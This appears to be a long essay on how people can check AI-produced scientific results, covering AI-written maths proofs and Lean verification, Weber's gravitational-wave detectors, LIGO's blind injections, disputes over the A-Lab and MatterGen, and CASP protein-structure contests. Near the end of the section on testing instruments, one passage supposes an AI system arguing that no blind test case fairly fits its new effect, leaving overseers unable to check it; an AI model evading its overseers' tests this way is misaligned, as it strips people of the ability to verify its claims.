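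This argument fails without the 1s, and the question is then much harder. Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. The version on the website was the easy one. Aristotle's proof was correct, and so was Lean's check, but the problem it solved was probably not the one Erdős meant to pose.

Problem 728 had a similar flaw. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by a certain margin. As first written, it allowed a = n, which makes the two expressions identical. Commenters on the website worked out the condition Erdős had probably intended, and in January 2026 the AI systems GPT-5.2 and Aristotle proved that version.

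More important results followed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture with a counterexample, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. It said finding the solutions cost about $2,000.

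One key step that summer combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, Scientific American reported. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". It therefore relied on concepts people already had, although no one had managed to produce it before.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speed in a finite time. The official description of this problem contains four statements, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

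On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version of the proof in Lean.

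The central strategy came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to combine an infinite series of layers, each well behaved by itself, into a flow that breaks down, but together the layers required a force that was not smooth. OpenAI and a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, relied heavily on this work.

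The 166-page paper is very hard to read, but its Lean code compiled, so there seems to be a consensus that the proof is correct, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He also said that, as things stood, "the paper doesn't teach us much".

A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the code. Their *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that an estimate in Lemma 8.6 is stronger in the paper than in the Lean version. The machine check therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still believes the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

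So the theorem probably still holds, because its truth depends on the code and the formal statement. But a mathematician who wants to know why it is true will read the paper, and may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof.

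OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 more, changing proofs, claims and assumptions. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results that lack a Lean proof, which are the majority.

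For those, someone has to read the manuscript. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said he would have binned it as a journal editor. Such reading is slow even for willing experts. First Proof, a contest in which AI systems attempt research-level problems, paid specialists to grade the entries in its June 2026 round and brought them together for two days. One of the organisers called the job "painful, thankless", Scientific American reports. Journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof.

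Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean proofs of all 30 would have saved him the work of checking them, but he would still have needed to know number theory to pick out the seven relevant ones.

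OpenAI has promised further formal proofs and corrections, but it has also announced at least one result that outsiders cannot check. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

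### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any limit stays as close as possible to a known estimate.

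Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code the next day and confirmed every step. In a four-page note, Alpöge says he chose the approach but that Claude "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). He admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

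Nobody could read 17 million lines of proof, but the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. Mathlib already contained a version a few lines long: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is normally undefined at 1, but Lean requires it to have a value there, so the statement excludes 1. A reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function, which any number theorist could do.

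*Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that specialists have certified the proof. It adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported comparing the formal statement with the real problem. Both can be true if the specialists checked only the proof's steps. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 percent.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's result. In late November their proof was less well verified than the Riemann proof, because nobody outside the team had checked it and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

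### Whether a theorem is true and whether it is worth having

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians' aim is to help people understand and think about mathematics, rather than to produce theorems. One example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought their proof was controversial mainly because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

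Maynard takes the same view of Navier–Stokes. He told NPR that the point was never only the answer, but also "the human understanding behind it". His argument is strong here. Real fluids are made of molecules, so the breakdown has no immediate practical consequences, and mathematicians had hoped mainly for new tools for studying fluids. They won't have most of what they wanted until somebody extracts those tools from the proof.

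The Riemann hypothesis is different, because many published theorems begin by assuming it. If the proof holds, all of them are now established, even though nobody can yet explain the proof. A programmer can also use AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method without knowing where it came from. Thurston's standard is too narrow for such cases, since knowing that something is true, or that it works, can be valuable by itself.

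Thurston had also seen what can happen when mathematicians prove results faster than they explain them. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, and published them in a terse style that few others could follow. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and some advised students to stay out of it because they thought Thurston would leave nothing to prove. He believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas. He proved fewer theorems himself, but many other mathematicians learned to use his methods.

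## Can an experiment settle a claim when reading the result depends on theory?

Anyone who doubts a formal proof can run Lean's kernel on it, and their opinion of the theorem doesn't affect the result. Experimental scientists rely on instruments instead. Designing an instrument requires a theory of how it works, and interpreting its readings often requires theory too. If both depend on the theory in dispute, someone who doubts that theory has no reason to trust the readings.

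### What a reading takes for granted

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. In his example, a visitor to a laboratory finds a physicist watching a small mirror swing on an iron bar. The physicist explains that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor sees the same mirror but cannot read a resistance from its motion without the theory of electricity. Duhem concluded that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis, in the theory of the instrument, or in some other assumption.

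Google and the company Molecule.one ran into this difficulty in 2026, when they used an AI system and a robotic laboratory to look for a new chemical reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the first round of 384 experiments largely failed. Chemists then found that nearly all the mixtures contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither they nor the AI system had noticed beforehand, so the failures did not necessarily mean that the idea was wrong. After the chemists replaced one of the ingredients and adjusted other conditions, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded.

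The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended Duhem's point to eyesight. Philosophy Now's *Challenging the Objectivity of Science* quotes his 1958 remark that "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball". Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thought the Sun circled the Earth, sees the Sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary Sun. Philosophers call this theory-ladenness, meaning that what counts as an observation depends on the observer's theory. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) finds something similar among AI researchers, who look at the same gains from larger models and see either progress towards one general intelligence or improvements on separate tasks.

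In its weak version, theory-ladenness means only that every reading depends on some theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* gives the example of a thermometer, whose readings would be worthless if certain claims about heat were false, even if the user had never heard of those claims. But a judge can rely on a reading without knowing the theory behind it, as long as someone has good reason to vouch for the instrument. A parent, for example, can find out that a child has a fever without knowing why mercury expands.

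In the strong version, the reading depends on the theory under test in a way that guarantees a favourable result. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis* remarks that if scientists always observed this way, they would only be telling themselves stories. The weak version is true of every instrument, but the strong version is true of at most some experiments, and one has to check each experiment individually.

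A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, but checking this once seemed to require a thermometer already known to be accurate. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault partly solved this problem by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better. This gave people with different theories of heat a reason to prefer air thermometers, although it didn't prove that they were accurate.

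### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls that his first paper on the subject, in 1975, set out the argument he later named the experimenter's regress. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarizes it as the view that a correct outcome is one produced by good apparatus, and good apparatus is apparatus that produces the correct outcome. Anyone building a detector for something never detected before seems to be caught in this circle. If the detector registers nothing, either there is nothing to find or the detector doesn't work.

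Most experiments avoid the regress because scientists agree on what success looks like. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins's book *Changing Order* treats building the TEA laser, a type of gas laser, as the normal case and the search for gravitational waves as the extraordinary one. Physicists found it hard to build the laser from published instructions, but they didn't have to argue about whether a finished one worked, because its beam could make concrete smoke.

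### Weber's aluminium bars

According to general relativity, violent events such as collisions between stars send out waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders that each weighed more than a tonne. He hung each cylinder in a vacuum and glued crystals around its middle, which produced a voltage when the metal changed shape. A wave of the right frequency, about 1,660 cycles per second, would make the cylinder resonate.

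Heat also makes a bar ring. Weber therefore put one bar in Maryland and another near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when both jumped together. Some of these coincidences would happen by chance. Suppose each bar jumps 100 times a day at random, and two jumps count as a coincidence if they fall within half a second of each other. Each jump in Maryland then has a one-second window for a match, and the expected number of accidental coincidences is

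100 × 100 × 1 / 86,400 ≈ 0.12 a day,

or about one every nine days. In 1969 Weber announced that he had recorded more coincidences than he calculated chance would produce, and that gravitational waves were the likely cause. In a follow-up paper in 1970 he estimated the accidental number without a formula. He delayed one record by some interval and counted again, since no wave could produce a match between jumps that really happened at different times. He found clearly more coincidences without the delay than with it.

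Other physicists were surprised by how strong the signals were. On the usual assumptions, to produce them our galaxy would have had to turn mass into gravitational waves so quickly that it could not have lasted as long as it has. By the mid-1970s, groups in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had built detectors, and none had confirmed Weber's results.

Few of these detectors were exact copies of Weber's, since their builders used different sensors, electronics and methods of analysis, often because they thought theirs were better. Weber could reply that the builders had left out whatever made his bars sensitive. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they disagreed about which of the other groups had done competent work and which differences between the detectors mattered. They could judge a detector that found no waves to be defective or sound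 depending on whether they believed in Weber's waves. Collins concluded that repeating the experiment could not by itself decide the matter.

By 1975 almost all of them had nevertheless decided against Weber. Collins gave much of the credit to a forceful public attack by one critic, whom he later identified as Richard Garwin of IBM. Some evidence suggests that Garwin's role was smaller. In the 56-page published record of a panel discussion on gravitational waves at a conference of the period, the physicist Tony Tyson's discussion of Garwin's experiment takes up one short paragraph.

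### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, reviewed the published arguments and found good reasons for the verdict. One was calibration, in which experimenters give the end of a bar a small electrical push of known energy and check whether their equipment and software register it. Weber's critics found that their method of analysis detected these pushes considerably better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape from the pushes, so his method could still be better at finding them. The critics then ran his method on their own data and still found nothing.

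Franklin also pointed to mistakes in Weber's analysis. David Douglass of the University of Rochester found an error in one of Weber's computer programs that had created false coincidences, which accounted for nearly all the excess on one tape. Weber admitted the error but denied that it explained his other results. Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between his bar and the one at Rochester. But one laboratory kept its records in Greenwich time and the other in American summer time, so he had matched jumps more than four hours apart.

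This second mistake was especially damaging. Records made four hours apart can't contain true coincidences, so Weber had accidentally tested his method on data with no signal and still got a positive result. Garwin suggested that this could happen because Weber adjusted the threshold for counting a jump as he went along, and a search through many thresholds will sometimes turn up an excess by luck. If each of 20 independent settings has a 5 percent chance of producing an impressive excess, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A reader can follow both objections without a theory of gravity.

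Collins answered that the calibration worked only because Weber accepted it. To use an electrical push as a stand-in for a gravitational wave, the physicists had to assume that both would affect the bar in the same way. A commentary on Collins's work at Cardiff University says that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this assumption. He could also have rejected two calibrations that did use gravity, one with a vibrating mass and the other with rotating dumbbells. Both made the bar ring through the changing gravitational pull of a nearby object, not through a wave from far away. In 1984 Weber proposed a theory of his detector under which such effects seem not to count as substitutes for waves.

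Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes Collins and Franklin as disagreeing about what breaks the experimenter's regress. Collins holds that an agreement from outside the experiment breaks it, while Franklin holds that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them.

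Collins is right that no calibration can force a determined opponent to give in. But rejecting the calibration would have weakened Weber's own case. He had designed his bars using general relativity, which also implies that a wave pushes on a bar in a way that experimenters can imitate. Without that theory, he would have had no reason to expect an aluminium cylinder to detect gravitational waves. His objection also would not have explained the coincidences he found between recordings made four hours apart.

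### Secret signals at LIGO

The physicists who eventually detected gravitational waves took more elaborate precautions. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, has two detectors, one in Louisiana and one in Washington State. Each sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and compares how long the light takes to return from mirrors at the far ends. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton.

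During some of LIGO's early runs, a few people had permission to add false signals by nudging the mirrors as a gravitational wave would. The hundreds of scientists analysing the data knew that this might happen but not whether or when it had. These secret signals test more than an open calibration does, because analysts who know that a push is coming can adjust their software until it finds the push, as Weber may have adjusted his thresholds.

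In September 2010 both detectors recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. The analysts nicknamed the signal the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. Using a refined version of Weber's delay method, they estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence less than once in 7,000 years. They spent about six months checking the signal and writing a paper announcing it. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that their colleagues had planted the signal. In an earlier exercise in 2007, the analysts had noticed a planted signal but judged it too weak to claim as a detection.

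The Big Dog showed that the detectors, the software and a large committee could together recognise a signal planted in the data, which Weber's group had never shown under blind conditions. But it showed only that the analysts would notice a gravitational wave if it moved the mirrors as expected, not that a signal nobody had planted was one. They still had to use time delays to rule out noise, and other sensors around the site to rule out passing lorries and earthquakes.

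LIGO's critics and supporters also had to share some assumptions. They had to agree that a gravitational wave moves mirrors as the nudges did, the same kind of assumption that Collins said Weber could have rejected. They needed some idea of a wave's shape, although LIGO also ran searches for bursts of any shape. And they had to trust the people who made the injections to keep them secret and later admit to them. After the first real detection in September 2015, one of the first things the scientists did was make sure that nobody had injected the signal.

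Evidence that doesn't depend on the nudges came in August 2017. LIGO and a similar detector in Italy, Virgo, recorded a wave from two colliding neutron stars, and about 1.7 seconds after the collision a satellite picked up a burst of gamma rays. Astronomers then searched the part of the sky the wave had come from and found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away. Even a sceptic who doubted all of LIGO's calibrations would have to explain how its scientists knew where to point the telescopes.

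### The A-Lab's crystals

An AI system was the experimenter in a recent dispute of this kind. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In their laboratory, the A-Lab, software chose recipes for compounds that other programs had predicted would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models inferred from X-ray measurements what the robots had made. The team reported making 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

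When X-rays pass through a powdered crystal, they come out strongly at certain angles, which show up as peaks in a graph. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Chemists can't read the structure directly off the graph, so they propose one, calculate the peaks it would produce, and adjust the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This method, called Rietveld refinement, can't find the right structure if it isn't among those proposed.

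Robert Palgrave of University College London objected within days of publication. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led a fuller analysis, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials at all. They examined 43 products, including some that the A-Lab had made only in part or with human help. Of the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of four problems:

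| Problem | Number of the 36 affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern was a very poor match for the data | 18 |
| The team had matched the data to a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem was that the prediction software lacked the concept of disorder. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom share the same set of positions at random. The calculations can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel, so they give each metal its own positions. The software can then predict an "ordered" compound that appears to be new, even though chemists have known the disordered one for decades.

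X-rays can sometimes distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. In a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the predicted order would make one peak 59 percent as high as the tallest, compared with 33 percent for the known disordered version. The measured peak was far too low for the ordered version. The A-Lab also claimed a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, but tin and antimony atoms differ by only one electron and X-rays hardly distinguish them, so the ordered and disordered versions produce almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could match the data with two known substances, one of them related to the ancient pigment Naples yellow. They argued that this simpler explanation was therefore better, and that anyone who claims a new material has to test whether known ones would explain the evidence equally well.

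The critics of the A-Lab's results had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their matches were definitive. But to dispute the results, they needed knowledge of disorder, which any specialist in solid-state chemistry has, and no special insight into the lab's machine-learning models.

Ceder replied in December 2023, before the full analysis appeared. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he supplied more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He also accepted that a person could do a better refinement, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not involved, thought that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made.

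Dairaghi (2026) reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that Nature published a correction in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36, and classed four as inconclusive from X-rays alone. Reviewers checked this work. The paper's title now describes the materials as "inorganic" instead of "novel".

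The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. This removes much of the conflict. If the robots were meant to make an ordered crystal and made the familiar disordered one, the critics can say that nothing was discovered while the team says that the synthesis hit its target. The two sides still seem to differ about some of the poor matches, but the paper no longer makes the claim that had attracted attention, that a machine had found dozens of unknown materials in 17 days.

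The Berkeley researchers have also changed how they read the data. *Dara* (Fei, 2025) describes a program that searches all the plausible combinations of crystals for a sample. When several match the measurements, it reports them all and leaves the choice to human experts or further tests.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

A similar dispute began with Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that proposes new crystals with properties a user requests. When Microsoft's researchers presented it in January 2025, they reported making one of the crystals it had proposed, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, in a disordered form with one tantalum atom for every two of chromium. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their X-ray data and found that tantalum made up 43 percent of the metal atoms, not 33 percent. That is slightly closer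 to the 50 percent in a compound that chemists first reported in 1971. The 1971 compound was in the data that MatterGen's developers used to check whether its predictions were new.

The same measurements can give two compositions because the result depends on how the analysis treats the vibration of atoms in the crystal, which weakens the peaks. Juelsholt found that the Microsoft team's refinement had set this vibration to zero, which is physically impossible, and he argues that this distorted their estimate of the amount of tantalum. His own model fits the data better. He admits that his figure could also be wrong, because the team had not described their instrument in enough detail for him to correct for its effects on the data, and he suggests measuring the sample again on a well-aligned instrument. He did not contact the team before publishing.

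Both sides accept that atoms vibrate and that X-rays reveal where they are, so a new measurement could settle the composition. No measurement could settle whether a new mixture of familiar ingredients counts as a new material, and Juelsholt says that chemists disagree about this. Someone who only wants a material that resists compression can ignore both questions and test its resistance directly. The Microsoft team measured a resistance of 169 gigapascals, and the half-and-half compound is already known to reach 181.

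### Testing an instrument on cases that nobody disputes

A judge who lacks the new theory can still use an experiment if they can test the instrument on cases that both sides accept. Before using the A-Lab's software to assess any new compound, chemists could have mixed known crystals in known proportions, hidden the recipes, and used the software to identify what was in each sample.

Suppose an instrument gives a positive reading for 18 of 20 hidden samples that contain the substance and for 1 of 20 that don't. A positive reading is then 18 times as likely when the substance is present as when it is absent:

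(18/20) / (1/20) = 18.

A judge can work this out without knowing how the instrument works or who designed it. The figure is rough with so few samples, but more would improve it.

The figure applies to a disputed case only if that case resembles the test samples in the ways that affect the instrument. Software that identifies every mixture of familiar crystals may still fail to tell whether tin and antimony atoms are ordered, because the two elements scatter X-rays in almost the same way. A chemist can explain this limitation from the number of electrons in each atom, without using the theory that predicted the compound. Weber's case was harder because nobody had a sample of a gravitational wave, so the physicists had to agree on a substitute.

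The same problem would arise if an AI system proposed an effect that people had never observed and supplied the instrument to detect it. Its overseers could ask someone else to prepare test cases and keep them secret from the system. But the system might produce an argument that no known case resembles the new effect closely enough to be a fair test. That argument might be correct, and overseers without the system's theory might be unable to tell. They would then have to look for another consequence of the effect that an instrument they already trust could detect, as telescopes did for LIGO in 2017.

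## What do blind prediction contests prove about a method nobody understands?

In 1818 the engineer Augustin Fresnel entered the French Academy of Sciences' prize contest on diffraction, the way light spreads around edges, with an essay that treated light as a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, thought light was a stream of particles. He worked through Fresnel's equations and found that they implied something that seemed absurd, a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from that centre, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Particles travelling in straight lines would leave the centre dark. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

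Poisson had to learn Fresnel's mathematics to derive this prediction, but he didn't have to believe that light was a wave. Arago could see whether the centre was bright without using either theory. Fresnel had not derived the spot himself, so he could not have adjusted his equations to produce it. Two astronomers had seen such a spot a century earlier, but their observations had not helped Fresnel.

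According to the Académie des sciences, Fresnel won the prize, but some historians think that later writers embellished the story and that far fewer scientists converted to the wave theory than the story suggests. Fresnel also believed that light waves travelled through an elastic medium filling all space, which the spot didn't confirm. Physicists later gave up the medium but kept the waves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a disagreement about how much such a success can establish. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell and John Herschel thought that successful predictions could prove a theory. Karl Popper later denied this and held that a theory that survives a test deserves only tentative acceptance.

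### How CASP works

Biologists have made this kind of test into a regular contest. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is much easier than finding the shape by experiment. Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested every two years how well people can calculate the shape from the sequence. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, describe the procedure:

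1. Laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or are about to, tell the organisers before they publish it.
2. The organisers release the sequence but not the structure.
3. Research groups submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structure, without knowing which group made which.

CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge and bars competitors from contacting them. Groups must also publish a short description of their method, or the assessors will not recognise their results.

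The best-known score is GDT, the global distance test. A computer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and counts how many amino acids are close to their correct positions, using one carbon atom in each to mark its position. It does this for four distances, measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. For each distance, the computer looks for the overlay that brings the most amino acids within it. The score is the average of the four percentages. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the counts might be:

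| Distance from the correct position | Amino acids within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 120 | 60 |
| 2 Å | 160 | 80 |
| 4 Å | 180 | 90 |
| 8 Å | 190 | 95 |

The score is then

(60 + 80 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 81.25

out of a possible 100.

A prediction can score high despite a serious local error. If it places 190 of a protein's 200 amino acids exactly and the other ten more than 8 Å from their true positions, it scores 95. If those ten form the pocket where a drug would bind, the prediction may be useless to someone designing the drug.

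### AlphaFold 2 and the rounds since

In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on structures laboratories had already published, in a blind prediction contest. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of calculating the shape of single proteins. That year, the best prediction for the median target scored above 90, and many predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

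The scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, when 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think the scores stopped rising because the remaining differences are mostly within the uncertainty of the experiments. The preprint *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every single-protein target in 2024. Large proteins are still difficult. No group scored 90 or higher on 21 of the proteins or parts of proteins, and 18 of these came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long.

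Results for other tasks in 2024 were much weaker. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes, which are several proteins joined together, to high accuracy. The preprint says that over 30 percent of the complexes were very hard and that each group got only about a quarter of these very hard ones right. Many of the hard ones consisted of an antibody attached to its target.

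Almost every structure prediction for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, was poor unless a similar structure was already known, and neural networks did no better than older methods. Experimenters had found six unusual pairings between the units of one RNA molecule. The closest prediction contained none of them and added one that wasn't there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

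Groups in CASP also ranked drug-like molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein. Assessors scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The result was 0.42, which means that, if there are no ties, 71 percent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving the groups the experimental structures did not improve their rankings.

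For the 2026 round, the organisers concentrated on these weak areas and gave antibody and similar immune complexes their own category. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several tasks, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their structures. The news came from the supercomputer centre, and the report gives rankings but no scores. A team can come first while getting most of the difficult complexes wrong, so the rankings don't show whether the problem is closer to being solved.

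### Why the assessors can ignore the method

AlphaFold's developers designed the network, but nobody can explain in chemical terms how it gets from a particular sequence to a particular structure. CASP's assessors don't need that explanation, because a laboratory can determine the protein's shape by experiment, independently of the prediction. The prediction and the experimental structure are both lists of atomic positions, which biologists already know how to read, so the assessors can compare them without encountering whatever concepts the network may use. The network could not have been trained on the experimental structure, because the laboratory had not yet published it.

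Experimenters rely on theory to turn their measurements into atomic positions, but biologists had tested that theory on thousands of other molecules before AlphaFold existed. CASP therefore avoids the experimenter's regress that troubled the search for gravitational waves.

The accuracy of the experiments limits how good a prediction the assessors can recognise. If a prediction is more accurate than the experimental structure, any difference between them still counts against the prediction. In 2024 an assessor compared how well each structure fitted the original electron-microscope data for some of the targets. For three of them, he could suggest improvements to the experimenters' structures.

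CASP can also test how well a system estimates its own accuracy. In 2024 one group supplied about 8,040 candidate structures for each protein, and other groups tried to pick the most accurate. On a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the best independent programs typically picked structures about 0.05 worse than the best available. Picks based on AlphaFold 2's estimates for its own structures were only about 0.02 worse. Although nobody understands the method, people have reason to rely on those estimates because CASP compared them with experiments.

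### Similar answers in the training data

A structure may be unpublished and still closely resemble one in the training data. *Calpha* (2026), which describes a general-purpose language model trained to predict protein structures, reports a test on 200 proteins whose structures appeared in early 2025. A program that only retrieved the nearest structure from the training data scored 0.844 out of 1. On such a test, a system that has learned a lot about proteins may score only a little higher than one that retrieves a similar structure.

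The similarity matters even more for predicting how a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, binds to a protein. AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems predict the protein and the ligand together, which researchers call co-folding. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of them on 2,600 complexes that became public after the systems' training data ended in September 2021. They measured how similar each complex was to the closest one in the training data by multiplying two figures, the overlap between the binding pockets and the overlap between the ligands as they sit in those pockets. If the pockets overlap by 80 percent and the ligands by 50 percent, the similarity is

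0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40 on a scale of 100.

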